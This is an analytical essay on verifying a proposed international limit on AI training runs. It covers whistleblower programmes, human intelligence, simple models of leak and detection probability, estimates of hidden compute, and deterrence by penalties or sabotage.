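Whistleblowers could be the fastest source because nobody has to find and recruit them. A technician who sees racks arriving at an unlisted building could report it the same week, given a safe way to do so. But whistleblowers' credibility is hard to judge, since the recipient usually knows nothing about them. Intelligence services have a similar problem with walk-ins, people who approach them unasked. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) notes that many of the most valuable agents began as walk-ins, but that most walk-ins are disturbed, lying, planted by the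 other side or otherwise useless. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, and the article appeared in the CIA's journal but gives his own views.

People who work on AI may have unusual reasons to reveal a secret project. According to Mulligan, many are uneasy about their work, and some care much more about AI's danger to humanity than about which country wins the AI race. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project will report it because they fear the result. That is plausible, but the project's recruiters would try to choose people without such doubts.

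Mulligan thinks intelligence officers without training in AI could fail to recognize valuable information from a source about chips or training methods, and would give all of them a basic course.

### Proposals for whistleblower programmes

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments protect whistleblowers by law, pay for information that proves correct, set up secure anonymous channels, provide legal support and job protection, and cooperate across borders. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million, 20 per cent of that sum.

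That programme works in a country whose government wants to receive the reports. A government might run a covert training project itself, and it could intercept messages, arrest informants or threaten their families.

Baker and colleagues focus on how an employee could reach an inspector. Encrypted messages offer little protection if a camera is recording the keyboard or someone has tampered with the computer. They propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured, perhaps near the company's offices. Every visit would last the same length of time, so a whistleblower would not stand out. The employees who attended could also report if the state had sent impostors or left someone out.

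Sending everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees, so the parties would have to choose the people most likely to know something. They would also agree in advance what employees may disclose. An engineer could report a hidden cluster, for example, but not hand over the company's code. To discourage invented stories, the programme could pay rewards only for independently confirmed reports.

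The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials who blow the whistle, along with their families and close associates. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them or restrict their movements, and non-disclosure agreements would not apply to their reports. Other parties would offer asylum, travel documents and help with safe travel. There are small-scale precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

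Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. This might restrain a state that was otherwise complying, but a state already hiding a forbidden training run would have little reason to worry about a second violation. The draft does not require rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think payments could strengthen the incentive to report, but that governments might see them as bribes to betray one's country.

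Scher and Thiergart wanted inspectors to interview employees in neutral places, with guarantees of the employees' safety, but the later draft would let the researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Few people would reveal a state secret in front of one of that state's officials, so this oversight would remove much of the benefit. Supervised interviews could still expose contradictions between employees' accounts.

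A good report also has to lead to an inspection. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and a state must open the site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. But the call requires consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Unless the negotiators changed that rule, either country could block an inspection of its own sites, and a whistleblower might risk prison without prompting one.

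Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year, early enough to be useful in the preparation period. But nobody has tested such a programme against a major power determined to defeat it. Baker and colleagues doubt that even good protection and rewards for whistleblowers would be enough if the state divided the work into small secret parts and chose loyal staff.

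### Open and closed societies

The same programme would probably work better in the United States than in China. American engineers can usually travel, hire a lawyer or call a journalist, and many signed an open letter to their government in July 2026. A classified American project would be harder to penetrate than an ordinary company, but its staff would still live in a society with independent newspapers and courts.

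China has recently made it harder for its AI specialists to leave. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop people from leaving if they suspect them of breaching controls on exports or technology trade and think the breach could endanger China's industry or technology, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Some leading specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need it too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, adds that the restriction is not a complete ban and that Beijing plans to extend it to more people over time.

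These controls are meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States, but they would also obstruct defectors. An engineer whose family cannot leave has a strong reason to stay silent, and the draft agreement's promise of asylum would help little. The agreement's ban on restricting whistleblowers' movements might not help either, because the exit controls apply before anyone has reported anything. The parties would need to agree beforehand that certain employees and their families could travel freely.

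China's Ministry of State Security is responsible for catching foreign spies. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the ministry had also been helping Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), a working group under the minister led the effort. A covert training project could therefore draw on people experienced in both secret procurement and counterintelligence.

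The report also shows that such campaigns can become known abroad. Faisal (2026) notes in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* that the report was based on interviews with current and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. By then the campaign had been running for at least two years. It is unclear how soon the officials' agencies learned of it, or whether they learned from people or from intercepted messages.

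A whistleblower programme might also look like espionage to Chinese officials. In June the ministry warned that foreign agencies were recruiting people online to take photographs and do paid research at military and technology exhibitions. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography* (2026) reports the ministry's view that public details can reveal important secrets when combined. A government with that concern would not readily let foreigners pay its citizens to report hidden chips. Baker and colleagues think states may accept a formal programme more easily than spying, because they can negotiate its limits.

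If both governments relied mainly on human sources, China would probably learn more about American violations than the United States would about Chinese ones. The CIA was still rebuilding its network in China more than ten years after losing it. American negotiators would therefore have more reason to insist on private interviews, inspections and technical checks.

### Does AI make human sources more valuable?

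Mulligan argues that AI will make human intelligence more important. As AI makes satellite images and other technical intelligence cheaper to collect and analyse, more countries will have them, and they will offer less of an advantage. A person can still report what leaders intend or what is on a computer with no outside connection. AI could also produce convincing fake communications. If a state faked ten phone calls for each real one, an agent inside might know which were real. If electronic messages became impossible to trust, agents could still meet their contacts in person or leave packages for them.

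The same article describes how AI would help catch those agents. Following a trained intelligence officer used to require several teams of people and a lot of waiting. AI can now search recordings from many cameras long after a meeting, recognising faces and picking out unusual movements. Mulligan thinks good technique can still defeat such surveillance, but that mistakes that are harmless today could soon be disastrous. A data-centre technician with no training in espionage would be in much greater danger than a professional.

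AI also makes it easier to fabricate evidence of a secret project. A fabricator once needed a good imagination and memory, and usually needed a government's help to forge convincing photographs. A language model can now produce the story, the documents and answers to likely questions. Agencies may also get better at detecting lies. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though it would doubtless do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent, interviews with 300 honest employees would produce about six false accusations. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

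Mulligan's main argument concerns the value of each additional human report, but a state that wants to verify an agreement needs to know how likely anyone is to report a violation at all. Individual reports could become more valuable even as they become much rarer. Mulligan accepts that, other things being equal, human intelligence as a whole is worth less when fewer people have access to the information.

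### Fewer people to ask

That number could fall quickly. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's models. AI systems can also work alone for longer. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours.

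Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the researchers have become unnecessary. But a project that wanted few witnesses could use AI to keep its team small. This would help most with a forbidden run in a declared data centre, where researchers are many of the people who know about it. Hidden sites would still need people to build and maintain them, and Baker and colleagues expect some human leaders and overseers to remain even if AI can do all the engineering.

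They also suggest requiring AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove this behaviour from a model, but whoever removed it could then disclose the project. The idea is untested and would add only a few potential witnesses.

Companies could also let in more outsiders. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would be well placed to notice a forbidden run at Anthropic, but a state running a secret project would not invite them.

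### How likely is a leak?

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of insiders. If N people know about a project and each has an independent chance p of exposing it, then

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per person (p) | 30 insiders | 300 insiders | 3,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With 300 insiders, close to the number of names on the GPT-4 list, the chance of exposure could be 3 per cent or 95 per cent, depending on p, the chance that any one insider talks, which nobody knows. Replacing nine-tenths of the insiders with AI would reduce the chance of exposure about as much as making each insider ten times less likely to talk.

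To expose the project, a person has to realise that something is wrong, be willing to report it, get the message out and convince the recipient. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. Multiplying them gives each insider a 0.25 per cent chance (p) of exposing the project, and 300 insiders would expose it about 53 per cent of the time. If regular private meetings with inspectors raised the chance of getting the message out from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise to 95 per cent. If surveillance instead cut the chance of getting the message out to 2 per cent, the chance of exposure would fall to 7 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but they show why Baker and colleagues put so much effort into giving employees a safe way to reach inspectors.

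The Soviet biological weapons programme offers a crude comparison. If it employed an average of 30,000 people during the 16 years before its first senior defector, it produced one such defector in 480,000 person-years. At that rate, a project employing 300 people for two years would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one. An AI project might leak sooner, since its staff could understand more of the whole project and an agreement might give them somewhere to report it. Still, the Soviet case is a reason not to assume that someone in a large workforce will talk.

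The model also assumes that insiders act independently, which is unlikely because they share the same guards, cover story and often beliefs. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that security is too tight for anyone to get a message out, and that otherwise p is 1 per cent. The chance of exposure with 300 insiders is then about 48 per cent instead of 95 per cent, and even with 3,000 it cannot exceed 50 per cent.

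A report may also come too late. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. If a project has a 95 per cent chance of exposure over two years, and the risk is constant, the chance of exposure in any four months is only about 40 per cent. Construction and hiring would give people more time to talk before the run began, unless the project used an existing building.

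### What silence and alarms are worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a covert project. It believes its human sources would report a real one 50 per cent of the time and would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if there were none. If no report comes, the chance that a project exists falls to

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5 per cent.

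If a report does come, the chance rises to

0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53 per cent.

Silence is therefore only mildly reassuring, and an alarm makes a covert project slightly more likely than not. Such an alarm would justify an inspection but hardly the end of an agreement. If surveillance reduced the chance of detection to 10 per cent, silence would lower the probability of a covert project only from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If AI-generated fabrications raised the false alarm rate to 20 per cent, with detection still at 50 per cent, an alarm would raise the probability from 10 to only 22 per cent.

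The government would need sources with a detection rate of about 91 per cent to lower its suspicion to 1 per cent just because they reported nothing. It cannot establish from the leak model or the historical record that its sources are that good, so human intelligence cannot replace technical checks, but it is more useful alongside them. If a second, independent check had the same error rates and also found nothing, the suspicion would fall to about 3 per cent.

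The value of human sources depends on where the forbidden training takes place. In declared data centres, seals, slow cables and later the verification devices can be the main safeguards, and employees can report attempts to defeat them. At small hidden sites, where nobody would install the devices, a tip from a supplier or technician may be the only warning, even after the preparation period has ended.

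## Would all this deter a covert training project?

Checks that would miss many hidden projects can still deter a government from training models in secret if the penalty for getting caught is heavy enough. During the preparation period, such checks would probably deter a government that expects only a modest advantage from cheating, but probably not one that expects AI to make it the dominant power permanently.

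### A rule for deterrence

Suppose a successful secret project is worth G to the government that runs it, getting caught costs L, and the chance of getting caught is p. On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If keeping the agreement counts as zero, cheating does not pay when

p > G / (G + L)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) makes the same comparison for hidden AI chips. Cankaya takes a similar rule from Aumann and Lindell's work on "covert adversaries", attackers who want to cheat without being caught.

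To deter a covert project, the other side needs a 50 per cent chance of catching the cheater if the penalty for getting caught is as large as the gain from success. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25 per cent chance is enough. If the gain is much larger than the penalty, the chance of catching the cheater must be very high.

| Value of success compared with cost of getting caught | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
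|---|---|
| One third | 25% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

A leader who believes that AI brings decisive power would be near the bottom of the table. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI far beyond human ability could give one state a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. Such a leader might accept a few years of sanctions to gain that much power.

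*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how much power AI would bring. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will neither make a disarming nuclear strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against one, because nobody could test such a system under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If so, cheating would gain a state much less than a monopoly. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. This also applies to the chance of getting caught, so detection methods that a cheater doesn't know about can't deter a project, though they may catch it.

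A hidden project might also fail even if nobody detects it. If an undetected project has a chance q of working, q × G replaces G in the rule. With a prize worth ten times the penalty and a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of detection needed to deter the project falls from 91 to 67 per cent.

Fear of AI could reduce the gain further, because a government that expects to lose control of a powerful system has little reason to build one. In an online debate about *Plan A*, one participant thought that governments worried enough to sign a drastic agreement would not want to cheat on it. Another replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. This reply is convincing for small violations, but less so for a race to build the most dangerous systems.

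### How much compute could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project estimated that a covert Chinese project would have 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity if diversion began a year before the deal. A team member has put the median at roughly 0.5 per cent and thought the figure for an American project would probably be similar, though the team had studied that case less closely. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer uses a working figure of 5 per cent.

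Clymer's 5 per cent is a share of one developer's or one country's compute, while the half a per cent is a share of the world's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese stock of about 2 million, 5 per cent of which is about 100,000. Half a per cent of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips is also about 100,000, if they average one H100-equivalent each. The two estimates nearly agree for China today, and they also match the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out.

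The same percentages would mean more chips later. *Plan A* assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 0.5% of that is one million.

Little evidence supports any of these estimates, and Clymer offers 5 per cent only as an example. Chip smuggling provides a rough check on them. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so at the median estimate more than half of the smuggled chips appear in neither. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's leading chips, more than double the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

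However, smuggling chips is easier than running a covert project. The smugglers had to deceive American officials but not inspectors inside China, and many of their chips may now be in data centres that a census would cover. Epoch AI's figures are therefore better evidence of how many chips can disappear from sales records than of how many a state could keep hidden under an agreement. Still, if the parties signed tomorrow and could not trace the smuggled chips, a cheater could start with several times the 100,000 chips that the other estimates suggest.

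### What could a hidden project achieve?

A state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could finish a training run a thousand times larger than the proposed cap in about four months. Using that hardware to overtake everyone else would be much harder.

In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, even if the state had prepared well. From its modelling, the team estimated that such a project had about a 10 per cent chance of secretly building, before 2040, AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. Another member put the overall risk at around 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other parties to abandon their limits. The two figures are compatible because a project can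 cause a crisis without staying secret or reaching that level of ability.

Both estimates assume *Plan A*'s rules, under which legal AI development continues slowly. A strict cap would hold legal models at roughly their current capability, so the level a hidden project had to overtake would not rise. One participant in the debate argued that a smarter AI would still have little to work with in a world with few robots and little other computing power. To turn the AI's ideas into military strength, the cheater would need factories and machines that others could see. That would give the other side a second chance to respond, unless the AI could do serious damage through computer networks alone.

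A cheater would also benefit from other people's research. Under *Plan A*, companies would publish their training methods, partly so that outsiders could judge whether they were safe. The team member who gave the 20 per cent estimate thought that about 38 per cent of progress in AI capabilities would then leak in a form that covert projects could use. With the tightest security this would fall to 7 per cent, but the wider world would learn almost nothing about safety. An agreement that required less publication would help a cheater less, but it would also make honest developers harder to supervise.

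### Why a long, announced preparation period may help a cheater

In the AI Futures Project's estimate, the cheater has a one-year head start, but a preparation period could last two years or more. If a state diverts 10,000 H100-equivalents a month, after one year it has 120,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 97 days. After two years it has 240,000, which could complete the same run in about 48 days. The second year gives the other side more time to notice the missing chips but halves the time it has to notice the run itself.

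A published timetable makes this worse because the cheater knows when each check will start and can finish the riskiest purchases and construction beforehand. The hidden chips would also become harder to find by their electricity use. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, new chips with the same total capacity would draw about 51 megawatts after two years.

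The greatest danger of delaying a deal may be that a cheater would start with better models. A state that already had a model able to do research could hide a copy and would need far less new training to pass the legal limit. A member of the *Plan A* team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI starts automating AI research. *Plan A* places the deal about a year before AI takes over the coding at AI companies, and the team would prefer an even earlier start.

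The parties can remove some of these advantages by counting chips and applying the cap from the first day. They could also keep their inspection plans confidential, but they couldn't easily negotiate for months without their own officials learning what was coming.

### Combining the chances of detection

No single check has to reach the required probability alone. If the checks succeed or fail independently, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, then

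combined chance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose a covert project lasts two years, and chip records have a 40 per cent chance of exposing it, satellites and electricity data 30 per cent, financial and procurement intelligence 20 per cent, and human sources 30 per cent. The chance that all four miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The chance of detection is therefore about 76 per cent, which is enough to deter a government that values success at up to three times the penalty.

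*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues for using financial intelligence. It estimates that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, and suggests that authorities could audit organisations that seem to be buying computing equipment without declaring it. This would work well against companies, but a government running a secret project would control the auditors, so the other side would have to rely on foreign banks, suppliers and intercepted orders.

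The formula is too optimistic because the checks are not independent. A secret project run well enough to evade one check is more likely to evade the others. Suppose half of all cheating states are careful, which cuts each check's chance of catching them to a quarter of its average, and the other half are careless enough to keep the averages the same. The four checks together would catch a careless state 96 per cent of the time and a careful one 27 per cent of the time. The average chance of detection falls from 76 to 61 per cent, but a careful government would base its decision on the 27 per cent, and would cheat unless the penalty were almost three times the prize.

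One check can also make another more effective. A tip can lead analysts to the right satellite image, as it did in Cuba, and an agency can use a suspicious purchase to work out which official to recruit. Good coordination between agencies could therefore bring the combined chance of detection back up.

Random inspections depend less on how much the agencies already know. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers 130 hidden clusters among 235,000 possible sites in the United States, and finds that fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would uncover at least one with 95 per cent probability. The calculation is

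1 − (1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ

where n is the number of visits. It takes about 5,400 visits to reach 95 per cent, so at 3,000 a year the search could last nearly two years. Larger clusters fit into far fewer places. For a cluster of 2,000 chips, the same paper estimates that there are fewer than a thousand suitable sites. If ten of those sites were hiding one, inspectors would need to visit only about 260.

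Even 260 visits would be far more than the 18 a year that New START allowed. Eighteen random visits would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one of the 130 small clusters. With so few inspections, the parties would have to choose sites based on intelligence instead of at random.

### Detection in time to act

Daley's point about late detection changes the deterrence rule. If a finished model would protect the cheater from punishment, p should count only detection that comes early enough for the other side to stop the project.

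Suppose the 76 per cent chance of detection over two years is spread evenly across that time. If a state needs a year to build its site and four months for the training run, and its rival needs three months to confirm the violation and respond, the rival must detect the project within the first 13 months to respond before the run ends. The chance of that is 54 per cent. If the chips and the building are ready before the checks begin, the rival has only the first month of the run to detect it, and the chance falls to 6 per cent. That would deter a government only if the harm from getting caught were about 16 times as great as the benefit of success.

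If the rival could respond faster, confirming the violation and acting within one month, it would have three months to notice the run, and its chance of doing so in time would rise from 6 to about 17 per cent. Later discovery would still be useful if the new model were less powerful than the cheater hoped, because the rival could then impose penalties.

### What could the other side do?

The simplest response to cheating is to resume development. This needs nobody's permission and denies the cheater the advantage of training alone. If workers have only unplugged the interconnects, they could reconnect them within days. The earlier advice to destroy the cables or ship them abroad conflicts with this, because it would also delay an honest party's response. The threat of resuming would do little to deter a government that expected to win an open race.

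Supply cut-offs would put more pressure on the cheater's economy. The countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines could stop exports, and China could restrict goods in which it leads the United States, such as rare earths and electrical transformers. Daley suggests graduated penalties that start with closer inspections or the loss of market access. These measures could make the consequences of getting caught considerably worse. But chips already in a hidden data centre would keep working for years, so an embargo might come too late to stop a training run of a few months.

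In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed sabotage as a deterrent. They called the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) and modelled it on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state would not make a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities.

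They argue that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because it requires no treaty and large data centres are easy to attack. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They also think a pause without verification would be "toothless", since each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would keep going itself. In their view, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections.

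During the preparation period, that threat could partly replace verification. It would work best against a large project that a state makes little effort to hide. A state has to find a hidden data centre before it can disable it, so MAIM depends on the same detection as the milder responses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that states could also threaten assets unrelated to AI. Such threats could raise the penalty even if the site's location remained unknown, but they would bring the two sides closer to an ordinary war.

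*Plan A* would build a similar threat into the agreement. New American data centres would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada, where each side could easily destroy the other's. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions kill switches controlled by the rival. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat would do little during the preparation period, because existing data centres would still be on their owners' territory.

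### False alarms and escalation

Progress toward dangerous AI is harder to detect than a missile launch, which weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the critic who wrote *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* pointed out that radar stations can detect a launch and that both sides know this. No instrument gives such a clear signal that a state is close to dangerous AI. The critic compared the situation to learning of a nuclear attack from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. Leaders might also suspect a rival of using the threat for other purposes, for example if the rival's economy depended less on AI chips.

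A related complaint is that *Plan A* offers no way to settle disputes short of destruction. A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement with open research would improve on the present. This is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it does not solve the problem of ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies. They call the idea speculative, and it could hardly be ready for the preparation period.

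Ambiguous evidence leads to false alarms. If the chance of a serious one is 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 per cent. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest states have less to gain from complying if they may suffer anyway. Let f be the chance that an honest state suffers the full penalty. Cheating then fails to pay only when

p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

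If the penalty is three times the prize, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 25 per cent when there are no false alarms. It rises to 29 per cent if the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, and to 40 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could provoke the attacks they are meant to prevent. A government that feared losing valuable equipment might strike first or destroy the equipment during a false alarm. Exposed data centres would not give leaders time to wait for better evidence, as nuclear forces that can survive an attack do.

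Covert sabotage can also leave a state unsure who attacked it, or whether anyone did, as Mueller discusses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Since training runs sometimes fail by themselves, the state could blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate. Miles Brundage warns of a worse case, in which a state believes a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent and feels it must attack first. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive should make leaders less fearful of this, but it also makes threats to bomb a nuclear power's data centres less believable.

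Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers. Governments could agree on the steps of the escalation ladder so that a cyberattack does not look like the start of a war. They could also build data centres far from cities, inspect them to avoid attacking those that only serve consumers, and prefer cyberattacks to missiles. These ideas and Cankaya's agreed steps for investigating failed checks support penalties that start small and are easy to reverse. Governments would need much stronger evidence to justify sabotage than to justify an inspection.

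Mueller also discusses rewards. If a state gets technology or market access for complying, cheating puts those benefits at risk, and the other side can withdraw them without attacking anyone.

### If the agreement collapses

An agreement can fail without any secret project. The *Plan A* team estimates about a 50 per cent chance that its deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded in the first ten years. Friedman cites a figure of 48 per cent from the team's own analysis. At a constant risk, 50 per cent over ten years would mean nearly 7 per cent a year, or about 13 per cent over a two-year preparation period. The first years could be riskier because neither side would yet have working verification devices.

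The team member who estimated a 20 per cent risk from covert projects considers collapse the bigger danger. They think the outcome would be slightly better on average after a collapse than after a covert project had overtaken the deal, but not by enough to offset the higher probability of collapse, 50 per cent. These numbers are personal judgements about one scenario, but the concern about collapse applies more widely. States openly quit both of the failed interim arrangements described earlier, the test moratorium and the one at Yongbyon.

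Better monitoring would not remove the main causes of collapse. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but doesn't give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. A deal that kept the United States ahead might look like containment to China, and one that let China catch up might be unacceptable to Washington. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections, and include concessions each side can reverse, outside help with disputes, and fixed notice periods before withdrawal.

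The aftermath of a collapse depends largely on how many chips the parties still have. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns about computing power that companies build up during a pause but are not allowed to use for dangerous research. If the deal broke down, they could turn all of it to that research at once, making the race faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The stockpile could also destabilize the pause itself. Forethought suggests that a single project using it secretly might reach superintelligence within a week, so each side would be tempted to move first.

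*Plan A* lets the stockpile grow because it favors progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms, which leak to covert projects more easily than guarded chips do. It relies on the threat of mutual destruction to remove the extra chips if the deal fails. An agreement that froze computing capacity from the start would leave less to destroy, but it would give up the extra computing power that *Plan A* would use for safer, less efficient methods.

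Better algorithms could still undermine either version. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario asked what would hold a deal together if researchers learned to build superintelligence with very little computing power. Either government could then run such a system without the other knowing. The chance of getting caught would be close to zero, so no realistic penalty would deter them. The agreement would last only if both governments feared the technology too much to use it even in secret.
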